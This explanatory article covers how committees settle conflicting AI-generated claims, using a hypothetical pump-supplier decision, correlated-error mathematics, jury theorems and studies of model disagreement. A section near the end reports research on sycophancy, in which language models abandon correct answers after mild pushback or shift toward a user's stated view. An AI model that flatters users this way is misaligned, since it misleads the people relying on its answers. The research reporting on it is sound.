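# How organizations settle disagreement among AI-generated claims in group decisions

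## The problem: conflicting, uneven and unlabelled AI answers in one decision

Groups make many of the decisions in an organization. A committee chooses a supplier, a panel of doctors settles on a diagnosis, and a flight crew decides whether to divert. Members now often consult AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot beforehand and bring the answers to the meeting. An AI-generated claim is a statement of fact, a forecast or a recommendation that an AI system produced and someone then presents to the group, whether or not anyone labels it as AI-generated. When such claims conflict, the group has to decide which to act on, or whether to act on none of them yet, a process called adjudication. Groups adjudicate by voting, deferring to the chair, asking another AI, or sending someone to check the documents, and some of these methods are better than others at producing right decisions.

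### The purchasing committee

In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer's five-member purchasing committee must decide whether a supplier will deliver an order of pumps on time. If the answer is yes, the committee signs the contract; otherwise, it pays more to a second supplier. The buyer, the production planner and the finance officer have each consulted an AI assistant. The buyer and the planner report "yes", and the finance officer reports "no". The engineer and the chair have not used AI.

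The committee does not know that the buyer and the planner gave the same model the same briefing file, a summary of the supplier's past deliveries, while the finance officer used a different assistant and other documents. Nor does it know that the planner used an assistant at all, because the planner presents the answer as personal analysis: "I've been through their record and I think they'll make it." The committee therefore believes it has heard two opinions in favour, one of them a colleague's own, and one against, when both opinions in favour came from the same model's reading of the same file.

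The committee has no record of each claim's provenance, meaning the person, AI system, prompt and documents it came from. With that record, the chair would probably spot the duplication within a minute.

### How usually reliable assistants can still mislead the group

Even if every assistant in the story is right about deliveries nine times in ten, the committee can still go wrong because the answers conflict, some members rely on AI more than others, or the planner doesn't disclose the source.

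When two assistants give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong, so a good average record is little help in choosing between them. Counting the answers, which gives two to one for signing, makes sense if the sources' errors are independent, meaning that when one source is wrong on a case, the other is no more likely to be wrong on it too. Errors are correlated when the sources tend to be wrong on the same cases. If the briefing file stops in October and the supplier lost its foundry in November, the buyer and the planner both have a wrong answer for the same reason, and a third member with the same model and file would very likely have brought it as well. The second "yes" should therefore not count in full, and how far to discount it can be calculated.

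Conflict can also have the opposite effect, leading a group to ignore advice it should have taken. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with advice from two AI agents and found that the teams rejected correct AI help more often when the agents disagreed. In the purchasing committee, this would mean dismissing both the "yes" and a correct "no" because the AIs disagreed.

Uneven reliance on AI would cause trouble even if only one assistant were involved. Suppose the buyer asks AI about nearly everything, while the engineer has never used an assistant but visited the supplier's plant last month and saw idle machines. The buyer arrives with a page of fluent reasons, and the engineer may well keep quiet about the idle machines, which are not in anyone's file.

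Researchers describe the possible mistakes as over-reliance and under-reliance, but define them differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) counts any acceptance of incorrect AI advice as over-reliance and any rejection of correct advice as under-reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses stricter definitions that also depend on the person's initial answer. Under its definitions, over-reliance means abandoning a correct initial answer for incorrect advice. The opposite error, which the paper calls incorrect self-reliance, means keeping an incorrect initial answer despite correct advice. The stricter definitions are better for assigning blame, since they leave out people who would have been wrong anyway. But they require an initial judgment, so they can't be applied to a buyer who asks the assistant before thinking about the supplier.

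A related term, automation bias, means relying on an automated aid instead of checking other available information. It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following wrong advice, as when the buyer votes "yes" on the assistant's recommendation although a letter about the foundry is in the office inbox. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not report it, as when nobody asks about the foundry because the assistant's list of supplier risks leaves it out.

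Both errors can occur with a good aid and a careful user. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

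Some evidence suggests that reliance on AI varies with rank. Executives are twice as likely as rank-and-file workers to trust AI over themselves, according to a survey that Peck (2026), in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, reported in October. Decision Marketing's *British bosses now ask AI whether they should use AI* covers a survey of 200 British chief executives and other senior leaders by the software company Confluent, in which 70% said they second-guess their own judgment when it conflicts with an AI recommendation. Both findings rely on self-reports, and Confluent has a commercial interest in the subject. Still, if the pattern holds, a senior person will often back the AI's answer in a group decision, and an engineer who disputes that answer will also have to contradict the boss.

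The planner may not be lying. *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025) cites research showing that users often attribute AI-generated output to themselves, and someone who chose the file, wrote the prompt and read the answer can sincerely feel that the analysis was theirs. Colleagues ordinarily take carefully reasoned work as a sign that someone thought it through. *The Fabricated Front* (2026), which analyses 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, argues that this inference becomes unreliable once people can produce such work without that thought. Whether or not the planner is sincere, the committee therefore takes the planner's "yes" for a human check on the buyer's "yes", when it only repeats the same AI output. If the engineer asks which deliveries in the record were convincing, the planner may have no answer.

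An "AI-assisted" label would only partly fix this. The committee would know that two members had used AI, but it could still count two votes. It would need more detail about where the answers came from, including the model and the file, to see that the votes are copies.

### What the committee should want

A method of adjudication should be judged by whether it leads the group to accurate shared judgment. First, the group's decisions should be right more often. This has to be measured over many decisions, since a careless committee can get lucky with a single shipment. Second, the group's confidence should match its accuracy, so that about eight in ten of the orders it calls 80% safe arrive when promised. That confidence determines how much the company spends on protection, such as a penalty clause or a small backup order. Third, members should be able to explain their decisions by pointing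 to evidence.

This last requirement is the most open to dispute. If one assistant really were better than the whole committee, the members could improve their record by copying its answer every time, though they couldn't give a reason for any of their decisions. *What is wrong with automation bias* (2026), a philosophical paper, objects that such deference interferes with people's duty to exercise their own judgment when the stakes are high. That might not persuade a purchasing manager who only wants good pumps, but there is also a more practical argument. The committee will know to reopen its decision when news of the foundry comes only if it knows that the decision rested on the October delivery record, and not just that the AI said yes.

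Speed, consensus and satisfaction are easier to measure than accuracy, and they can all improve while accuracy falls. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026) describes a pilot in which two Microsoft researchers gave three teams of four researchers 100 minutes and several AI tools to produce an empirical paper. The tools generated text faster than the teams could evaluate it together. One team named "combining outputs generated individually" among its main sources of friction, and another said that a single member had combined the outputs "subjectively". Observers logged 33 uses of AI but could record what became of the output in only six. The pilot had no comparison group, and the gaps in the log may partly reflect overworked observers, so it cannot show that AI caused the trouble. It does show how one member can settle differences between AI outputs without the team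 noticing that there were any.

Consensus is weak evidence that a group has made a good decision. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) gave people advice from panels of AIs and found that strong agreement within the panel fostered over-reliance, whereas a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform. A unanimous committee may have been persuaded by the evidence or only by the fact that everyone agreed. Satisfaction is even weaker evidence. In the Confluent survey, 65% of the leaders said that decision-making had become less collaborative since they adopted AI. Some may regret that and others may like having shorter meetings, but neither reaction shows whether the decisions were good.

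### Asking one AI to check another

A committee that notices its conflict can easily ask another assistant to break the tie, and organizations already do something similar routinely. In *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, Woollacott (2026) reported on research by the company GWI, which found British business leaders using one AI to fact-check another. In the same research, 56% of leaders said they had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading.

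Databox's *Using AI You Don't Trust* (2026) reports a survey of just over 100 business users. Asking a different AI the same question was the most common way to check an answer. In the past month, 37% had done this, while 23% had recalculated the numbers from the source data. Databox also showed respondents an AI-generated business summary containing three planted errors, along with the data needed to find them. Only 5% caught all three, and a quarter caught none. Among those who engaged with the test, people who recalculated from source caught nearly three times as many errors as people who cross-checked with another AI. The sample is small, people who recalculate may simply be more careful, and Databox sells the remedy it recommends, software for connecting AI to company data. The direction of the result is still plausible, because a second assistant working from the buyer's briefing file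 cannot learn about the foundry from it, whereas a phone call to the supplier might reveal it.

Software companies now build cross-checking between AI models into their products. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) announced two such features for Microsoft's office assistant in March. In Critique, one model drafts a report and a second reviews and improves it before the user receives it. In Council, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each write a full report, and a third "judge" model summarizes where the two agree and differ. Microsoft tested Critique on 100 research tasks and found that adding the reviewer raised scores for factual accuracy by 2.58 points, a smaller gain than for breadth and depth (3.33) or presentation (3.04). The grader was also an AI model, so the test relied on one AI checking another's work, the same practice it was meant to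 evaluate.

According to Microsoft's user instructions, Council keeps both original reports next to the summary, so committee members can see the conflict and settle it themselves. Critique gives them a single report that the software has already revised to address the reviewer's objections.

Executives who favour such arrangements usually insist on separate systems. *Agentic AI systems are doing more and more work* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes the founder of one AI company, who told a conference in June, "You don't want AI to grade its own work." The advice is sensible, but two separate systems can read the same incomplete file and may have learned the same mistakes in training. Researchers can measure whether systems share these flaws.

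### What different kinds of evidence can show

A committee can use probability theory to calculate exactly how much to change its view when two sources agree, but only if it knows each source's accuracy and the correlation between their errors. Researchers measure such numbers for language models by asking many models the same questions, with known answers, and counting how often they fail together. These tests involve no human participants, and the figures quickly go out of date as developers replace their models.

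Experiments can establish cause and effect because the experimenter decides who sees which AI answer and when that answer is wrong, but they are somewhat artificial. *Augmentation or erosion?* credits the mammogram experiment with strong internal validity, meaning that its design supports the conclusion about the people tested, but warns against applying its percentages directly to a clinic because the AI was simulated. Experiments on groups are also scarce. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) observes that the productivity studies it covers mostly concern individuals and that evidence on collective work remains limited. Results about one person using one assistant may not apply to groups.

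Experiments can measure how people treat a colleague who admits to using AI. Researchers can also survey people about how often they leave AI contributions unlabelled, but the results depend on honest answers from those who hide their use of AI. Surveys would also miss a planner who sincerely believes that an AI's analysis was their own.

Breast screening involves real stakes, and its decisions can eventually be checked fairly reliably because missed cancers tend to show up later. Many screening programmes also have a formal rule that when two readers disagree, a designated person or panel decides, which is called arbitration. But the readers answer a much narrower question than the committee's, and the AI reads images without arguing for its conclusions. Aviation and ship navigation offer long experience with fallible instruments, including crew resource management (training crews to share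 information and challenge one another) and the idea of distributed cognition, which holds that people and their instruments together carry out reasoning that no one member does alone. Observing such teams in the field can show how they catch errors during real work, but seldom what would have happened under other rules. Tests of structured procedures, such as having members write down their estimates before they talk, compare different rules on questions with known answers, but a real committee with a deadline and a boss in the room might not keep to the procedure.

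## What agreement and disagreement between sources can prove

The purchasing committee has heard two answers of "yes" and one of "no". The classic argument for going with the majority is the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to an odd number of voters answering a yes-or-no question. If each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, a larger panel is right more often, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. When each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time on a panel of three, 84% on a panel of five, and 90% on a panel of nine. If each voter is right less than half the time, a larger panel is right less often. When each is right 40% of the time, the majority on a panel of three is right only 35% of the time.

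The theorem's independence condition allows two good forecasters to agree about most orders, because both usually get the answer right. It rules out any link between their answers that remains once the true answer is fixed, such as one created by a shared briefing file or by a question that is unusually hard for everyone.

When sources' errors aren't independent, a majority vote can be less accurate than each source alone. Suppose three sources are each right 70% of the time. On 55% of questions all three are right, and on the other 45% exactly two are wrong, with each pair wrong equally often. The majority is then right only 55% of the time, even though the error correlation between any two sources is only about 0.29. Real errors seldom follow such a neat pattern, but the example shows that a committee can't infer the accuracy of its vote from the accuracy of its members.

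### How many independent votes a panel is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures the loss of independence with a formula from survey statistics. If k is the number of sources and r is the average error correlation between pairs of them, the effective number of votes is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula for n_eff comes from the variance of an average. The average of k independent, equally noisy estimates has 1/k of the variance of a single estimate. If the errors have pairwise correlation r, the fraction is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k instead, and n_eff is the number of independent estimates whose average would have the same variance. It falls from k when r = 0 to 1 when r = 1, however many sources there are.

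At r = 0.4, two sources count as 1.43 effective votes, three as 1.67, nine as 2.14 and a hundred as 2.46. The total cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2.5 here, so after the first few sources the committee gains almost nothing by asking more of the same kind. Kohli's panel of nine language models had roughly two effective votes, so an r of 0.4 is not extreme.

The formula works best when all the pairs are about equally correlated, which isn't true of the purchasing committee. The buyer's and planner's answers are copies (r = 1). If the finance officer's errors are unrelated to either (r = 0), the average correlation is one third and n_eff is 1.8, although the committee has two separate sources. The figure is below two because a simple count gives the copied answer double weight. A reasonable n_eff also doesn't guarantee a good vote. The three sources whose errors came in pairs have an n_eff of 1.9,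 but their majority was worse than any one of them.

### Shared errors

An error that two sources share is dangerous because it produces no warning. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call it false agreement when both accept the same false claim. If the sources wrongly accept false claims at rates p1 and p2, and r is the correlation between those errors, the rate of false agreement is

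FA = p1p2 + r·sqrt(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared causes. False agreement (FA) can't exceed the smaller of the two error rates, because two sources can't share more errors than the more accurate one makes. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of sources with error rates of 10% and 5%. Their false agreement is 0.5% if they err independently but could be as high as 5%, a tenfold difference that can't be detected from the sources' accuracy alone.

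A second formula gives the share of the better source's errors that the other source exposes by disagreeing:

share exposed = 1 − FA / min(p1, p2)

To apply these to the committee, we assume that "on time" and "late" are equally likely beforehand and that each source errs equally often in both directions. FA is then the chance that both sources are wrong on an order, and the other combinations follow by subtraction. For example, if two sources are each right 90% of the time and r = 0.4, both are wrong 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 4.6% of the time and both are right 84.6% of the time. They agree on 89.2% of orders, so when they agree they are right 84.6 / 89.2 = 94.8% of the time.

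| | Independent errors | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Two 90% sources** | | |
| Both wrong | 1.0% | 4.6% |
| Right, when they agree | 98.8% | 94.8% |
| Share of one source's errors that the other exposes | 90% | 54% |
| **A 90% source and a 70% source** | | |
| They disagree | 34% | 23% |
| The better source is right, when they disagree | 79% | 93% |
| The better source is right, when they agree | 95% | 89% |

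The drop from 98.8% to 94.8% roughly quadruples the chance of being wrong after an agreement, from about 1 in 80 to about 1 in 20. A company that bases its penalty clauses on the 98.8% figure will have too little protection.

The lower half of the table shows that shared errors make agreement weaker evidence but make disagreement a stronger reason to back the better source. When errors are independent, the 90% source is wrong while the 70% source is right on 7% of all orders, so the weaker source's disagreement is worth considering. At r = 0.4, the weaker source shares most of the better source's errors, so the better source is wrong alone on only 1.5% of orders, while the weaker source is wrong alone on 21.5%. The weaker source is therefore the one in error in nearly every conflict. The 90% source is right slightly more often when the 70% source contradicts it (93%) than when the 70% source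 agrees with it (89%).

None of this helps when the two sources are equally reliable. If two 90% sources disagree, each is right half the time, whatever the correlation between them, and the committee is back at even odds. The same applies to the pumps if the finance officer's assistant is as reliable as the buyer's. The duplicated "yes" counts once and the "no" cancels it, so the chance of delivery on time is 50%. A committee that treats the three answers as independent will put it at 90%.

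Looking for a less similar second source is sensible, but Gorbett and colleagues point out that such a source may also be less accurate. A source that is 70% accurate and makes independent errors would expose 70% of the buyer's assistant's errors, compared with 54% for a 90% accurate source whose errors are correlated with the assistant's. However, it would also raise false alarms on 27 of every 100 orders, compared with about five for the correlated source. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much work it takes to investigate an alarm.

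A committee can usually estimate p1, p2 and r only from past questions whose answers it now knows. Gorbett and colleagues describe a method that partly removes this need. Someone asks each source about a claim and, separately, about its opposite, for example that the pumps will arrive on time and that they will arrive late. A source that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so if two sources both accept both, they share an error, even if nobody yet knows the truth. In the paper's example, two sources judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in ten. In six of those ten they also both accept the true statement, so the check detects six shared errors and misses four. It misses the cases where both sources are consistently wrong. A model working from the October file would probably make this kind of error, because the file coherently supports the prediction that the pumps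 will be on time and gives no reason to predict that they will be late.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Correlation neglect means treating sources that share evidence as if they were independent. A person with a single AI assistant can make this mistake too. If the assistant has read the same delivery record as a buyer, it will tend to confirm what the buyer already thinks, and the buyer may take this as an independent second opinion.

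Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, published a mathematical model of this mistake in February. A person and an AI both estimate an unknown number, such as how many days late the pumps will be. Each has some of the available pieces of evidence, or cues, and the overlap λ is the fraction of the AI's cues that the person already has. Precision, written τ, measures how informative something is, and is the inverse of the variance of its errors. The person has some general background knowledge (precision τ0), a personal reading of the case (τH) and the AI's estimate (τA). A person who neglects correlation judges each precision correctly and weights each estimate accordingly, but assumes that the AI's cues are all new. The expected squared error is then

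1/T + 2λτA/T², where T = τ0 + τH + τA

The first term is the error with no overlap, and the second is the error that overlap adds. Without the AI, the error is 1/(τ0 + τH).

By this comparison, the AI always helps if the person already has less than half of its cues. If the person already has more than half, the AI does harm until its precision exceeds (τ0 + τH)(2λ − 1). Below that point, the AI adds little new information, and the person gives too much weight to the familiar cues, including anything misleading in them.

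In this region a more accurate AI can make the decision worse. When τ0 and τH are both 1 and the overlap is 0.7, the person's expected error alone is 0.500. An AI with precision 0.2 raises it to 0.512, and one with precision 0.33 raises it to 0.514. Further improvement lowers the error. The AI no longer does harm at precision 0.8, and at 1.0 the error is down to 0.489. Greater accuracy therefore makes the decision worse only when the AI is fairly weak and the overlap is large. A person who allowed correctly for the overlap would never do worse for having seen the AI's estimate.

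In a November follow-up, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, the same six researchers (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the estimate with a choice between two answers and added a measure of trust, the weight a person gives the AI relative to what its evidence deserves. For a person who ignores overlap entirely, harm becomes possible once λ exceeds 1 minus half the trust level. The threshold is 0.5 with full trust and 0.75 with half trust. Some distrust therefore protects people who don't notice that the AI is repeating their own evidence, but they also gain less from a strong AI that has new information.

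This second paper, which builds on the February one, is the MIT study that the university's news office reported on 30 November. Zewe (2026), in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, names Kong as its lead author and says the team will present it at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, a large machine-learning conference. Zewe opens by saying that even the most capable assistant won't improve a person's accuracy if the person doesn't realize that it is repeating what they already know. That is true when the overlap is complete, but when it is partial, the equations allow a capable enough AI to help even someone who ignores the overlap.

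Double-counting evidence distorts confidence far more than it reduces accuracy. In the November model, with full trust and an overlap of 0.9, the worst possible AI lowers the accuracy of a person who is right 76.0% of the time alone to 75.1%. If an AI repeats exactly the evidence that made a person 80% sure, and the person counts it twice, they will be 94% sure, although their choice and its accuracy stay the same. In a committee, that overconfident person can override a colleague who has new information.

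Kong and colleagues tested their model on data from an earlier experiment, ChatBench, in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two AI models from 2024. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. The workers mostly erred by trusting the AI too little, giving it only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The estimated overlap was small, 0.07 for the stronger AI (GPT-4o) and 0.13 for the weaker one (Llama-3.1-8b). At the workers' level of trust, harm would require an overlap above 0.86, so the harmful case remains theoretical. The data also ruled out complete correlation neglect. Overlap may be much higher for a committee whose members feed their own briefing files to an assistant than for someone answering quiz questions.

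### How a non-expert can choose between experts

The formulas take each source's reliability as known. A chair who has two conflicting reports and no knowledge of foundries must first find some reason to trust one more than the other, and philosophers have studied this problem in the case of human experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice, someone without usable opinions of their own on a subject, can justifiably believe one expert over another, and considers five kinds of evidence:

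- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's;
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals of the experts by third parties, including formal credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

Arguments are of limited use to a novice, who often can't check the premises or judge how well they support the conclusion. Goldman thinks a novice can still learn from how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. But Goldman warns against relying on quickness and smoothness, which a skilled debater can show without knowing more. That warning matters more with AI assistants, which reply fluently to almost anything, whether or not the replies are sound.

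Evidence of a source's interests is often easier to get. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Someone who knows nothing about oncology can use that difference when deciding how much to trust a study's conclusions.

Goldman considers track records perhaps the best evidence of all. A novice who can't judge an expert's answer when it is given can sometimes check it later, because some questions become easy with time. In 2000, only someone with specialist knowledge could say whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. Whether pumps will arrive on time is the same sort of question. A committee that records each assistant's prediction and the actual delivery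 date can score the prediction without any expertise.

Goldman's argument about agreement among experts is close to the probability theory above. A guru has followers who believe whatever the guru believes. They are as reliable as the guru, but someone who has already heard the guru's opinion learns nothing from theirs, however many followers there are. Goldman shows why with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Once expert X has endorsed a claim, expert Y's endorsement multiplies the odds that it is true by the probability that Y would agree with X if the claim were true, divided by the probability that Y would agree if it were false. For a blind follower, both probabilities are 1, so the odds don't change. A follower who agrees only 80% or 40% of the time also adds nothing if that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong.

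For two 90% sources with independent errors, the ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9. If their errors correlate at r = 0.4, it is 0.94/0.46, or about 2. For the buyer and the planner it is 1. It is below 1 for the 70% source that shares most of the 90% source's errors, which is why that source's agreement was slight evidence against the claim.

The ratio can exceed 1 even if Y does not work in complete isolation. Goldman describes two ways Y might avoid X's mistake. Y may have separate evidence, like a second eyewitness, or may start from X's reasons, look hard for objections and accept the conclusion only after answering them. The planner could do the second by checking the buyer's answer against the delivery records. That check would have some value even though the planner began with the same file, whereas running the file through the same model again has almost none.

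The philosopher John Pollock, in a personal communication that Goldman discusses, defended judging a claim by how many experts support it. He held that we may provisionally assume one factor doesn't affect another when we have no reason to think it does. A novice who knows of no link between two experts may therefore treat their opinions as independent until evidence of a link turns up. Goldman replies that this is the wrong starting assumption, because people who work in the same field are very often influenced by the same third parties, and novices can know this without knowing the details.

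Pollock's rule has a practical advantage, since nobody can investigate every possible link before every decision. But Goldman's argument is stronger for AI assistants. Developers train different models on much of the same public text, and researchers have measured substantial correlations between the models' errors. A committee should therefore assume that two assistants are partly correlated unless it has evidence that they are independent.

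*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) accepts that novices have little hope of settling such questions themselves, because experts are better trained, but argues for abandoning the problem as Goldman framed it. Goldman defines the novices in his problem as having to judge before they can learn more, but a committee chair can often postpone the vote for a day and telephone the foundry.

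### Voting, averaging, weighting and deferring

If the committee must decide with the answers it has, it can take a majority vote, average the answers, weight them by track record, or follow the source with the best record. For yes-or-no answers from independent sources, the best weight is the logarithm of the odds that the source is right. This is about 2.20 for a 90% source and 0.85 for a 70% source. Two 70% sources together can't outweigh a 90% source, but three can. The results for five sources are:

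| Sources | Majority vote | Weighting by track record | Best source alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five 70% sources, all independent | 84% | 84% | 70% |
| One 90% source and four 70% sources, all independent | 89% | 92% | 90% |
| One 90% source and four copies of a single 70% source | 70% | 70% if the weights ignore the copying, 90% if they allow for it | 90% |

Majority voting does well when the sources are independent and about equally good. In the second row, it does worse than deferring to the best source because the four weaker sources sometimes outvote the better one when it is more likely to be right. Weighting by track record corrects this, since the best source is then overruled only when all four others oppose it. But in the last row, weights that ignore the copying do no better than a simple vote. Each copy's 70% record is accurate, but the four copies always give the same answer,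 so they overrule the better source whenever they disagree with it. A committee that carefully scores its assistants can therefore still fail if it doesn't record where each answer came from.

Averaging is the natural method for quantities. Suppose one source's estimates of delivery time are typically off by 5 days and another's by 10. If their errors are independent, a plain average is typically off by 5.6 days, worse than the better source alone. Weighting each estimate by its precision, which gives the better source 80% of the weight, reduces the typical error to 4.5 days. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the weaker source is zero, and the committee should use only the better estimate.

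Averaging probabilities has a different bias. If two sources each put the chance of on-time delivery at 90%, the average is 90%. That is right if one source is a copy of the other, but too low if they are independent, in which case the chance should be 98.8%. Averaging therefore prevents a committee from gaining confidence when sources merely repeat each other, but also when they corroborate each other independently.

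Deferring to the best source avoids the double-counting and is hard to improve on when sources are correlated. Kohli found that the best single model roughly matched or outperformed the majority of nine in every test. But identifying the best source is difficult. Over ten past orders, a source that is right 70% of the time has about a one-in-five chance of scoring at least as well as one that is right 90% of the time, if their errors are independent. Error correlation takes even longer to estimate. Over 100 orders, two sources that are each right 90% of the time would both be wrong about once if their errors were independent and about five times if their errors were correlated at r = 0.4, so even a company with years of records will have only a rough estimate.

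A track record also leaves out what someone can learn by reading the answer. Kong and colleagues used the ChatBench data to simulate a rule that settled each conflict between worker and AI from just two numbers, the worker's stated confidence and the AI's past accuracy on that question. The rule would have raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points over the workers' own choices with GPT-4o, largely by following the AI more often, but lowered it by 1.4 points with the weaker Llama model. The researchers attribute this to the workers' ability to see the AI's specific answer and judge its reasoning, which the rule could not do.

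In the committee's case, the assistants' answers cancel out and leave an even chance that the pumps will be on time. The engineer saw idle machines at the plant, which is separate evidence. Even if such an impression is right only 70% of the time, it lowers the chance of on-time delivery to 30%. If the committee had counted the three AI answers as independent, it would still put the chance at 79% after hearing the engineer's report, and it would sign.

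## Measurements of how language models disagree and err together

The right response to two conflicting AI answers depends on why they differ. The finance officer's "no" might come from documents the buyer never saw, in which case someone should read them. It might also be chance variation that would disappear if the finance officer asked again. Six causes are common, and several can operate at once.

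### Why two assistants give different answers

Some of the variation is random. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software usually picks at random among the likelier ones, so the same model can answer the same question differently. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports a test in which models predicted a survey respondent's answers ten times from the same profile. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored about 0.97 on one survey and GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60. Making the software always take the likeliest word does not fully remove the variation. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that between 1.2% and 2.3% of results still changed when small open models were rerun on mathematics problems in that mode.

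A model's average score can hide this instability. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of how well models operate particle-physics software, ran ten model set-ups on 28 tasks, five times each. Average scores barely changed between runs, but 49 of the 280 model-task pairs switched between pass and fail at least once.

If the buyer and the planner gave one model the same file and question and got opposite answers, the committee would have one inconsistent source, and neither answer would deserve much weight. Asking the model several more times would show how often it gives each answer, but an answer it gives consistently can still be wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that graduate students had collected from three GPT-4.1 models by asking each question 50 times. When the largest model gave the same answer to a graduate-level science question at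 least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases.

Small changes in a question can also change the answer. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions came in groups of four close variants, with names, clauses or layout changed. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always failed and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

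These error rates don't apply to ordinary office questions, because the researchers kept only questions that some model had already gotten wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On text alone, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the stricter test. For the top 12 models, most groups of variants with any failure had just one troublesome variant, so a committee member who asks a question in two or three ways has a fair chance of exposing a weak answer. Changing the order of the options is another easy check. Ding found that GPT-4.1-mini's most common answer kept the same content across different orderings on only 35% of 48 science questions.

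The third cause is the user's own opinion. Models tend to shift towards whatever view the user expresses, which is called sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarizes studies from 2023 and 2024 in which pushback as mild as "Are you sure?" made chat models abandon a correct answer on 10% to 80% of items, depending on the model and the wording. More recent models are also sycophantic. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) measured the shift in six models and found that it was larger when the user stated the view more firmly. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that, on questions three models reliably answered correctly, a user's wrong opinion overturned more answers when it was repeated over several rounds.

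Two conflicting AI answers may therefore only repeat a disagreement between two colleagues. If the buyer wrote "I'm confident they'll deliver, do you agree?" and the finance officer wrote "I'm worried about this supplier", the assistants may have added little to either opinion. The committee can avoid this by agreeing on a neutral question before anyone consults an assistant. Bhalla and Gligorić found that telling a model not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired, while asking it to consider how it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite reduced sycophancy to near zero.

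Disagreement is more useful when it arises because models were given different documents. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access or supporting documents. Two of the ten hardest questions concerned an administrative resolution the models had not been given, and another depended on a 2024 court ruling too recent for their training data. At most one model answered each of these correctly. Supplying these texts would probably have helped, but polling more models would not. If the finance officer's documents include news of the foundry and the buyer's don't, the committee should combine the documents and ask again.

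Models also differ in knowledge. In the Colombian test, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5% and the weakest scored 57.7%, and the models disagreed on two thirds of the questions. When both assistants have the same material, the committee can instead use their track records to choose between them.

Finally, the question itself may be ambiguous. "On time" could mean that the pumps leave the factory by the agreed date or that they reach the plant by then, and two assistants could each be right about a different meaning. In a test described in *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), researchers ran the same 44 questions about one paper through the same model eight times. Answers about what data the paper used were more consistent than answers explaining the paper's choices. When a question is ambiguous, the group should rewrite it or split it in two before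 deciding which answer is right. But ambiguity doesn't always produce disagreement, and *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) warns that models can consistently choose the same plausible but wrong reading.

### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question wrongly. They compared every pair of models in two large public collections of multiple-choice results, one covering 71 models and about 14,000 questions, and the other 349 models and about 12,000 questions. In the first collection, the two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if models picked among the wrong options at random. In the second, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected at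 random.

Random picking is a low baseline for agreement, because exam writers make some wrong options more tempting than others, so two people who don't know the answer would also choose the same wrong option more often than chance predicts. The reason makes little difference to a committee, which gets the same false agreement either way. Kim and colleagues also found that pairs of models agreed on errors more often when they came from the same company, shared an underlying design, or were more accurate. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes are common to several models.

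Shared mistakes also make AI models less reliable at checking one another. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because wrong answers that matched the grader's own were counted as correct. The overstatement tended to be larger for models from the same company as the grader.

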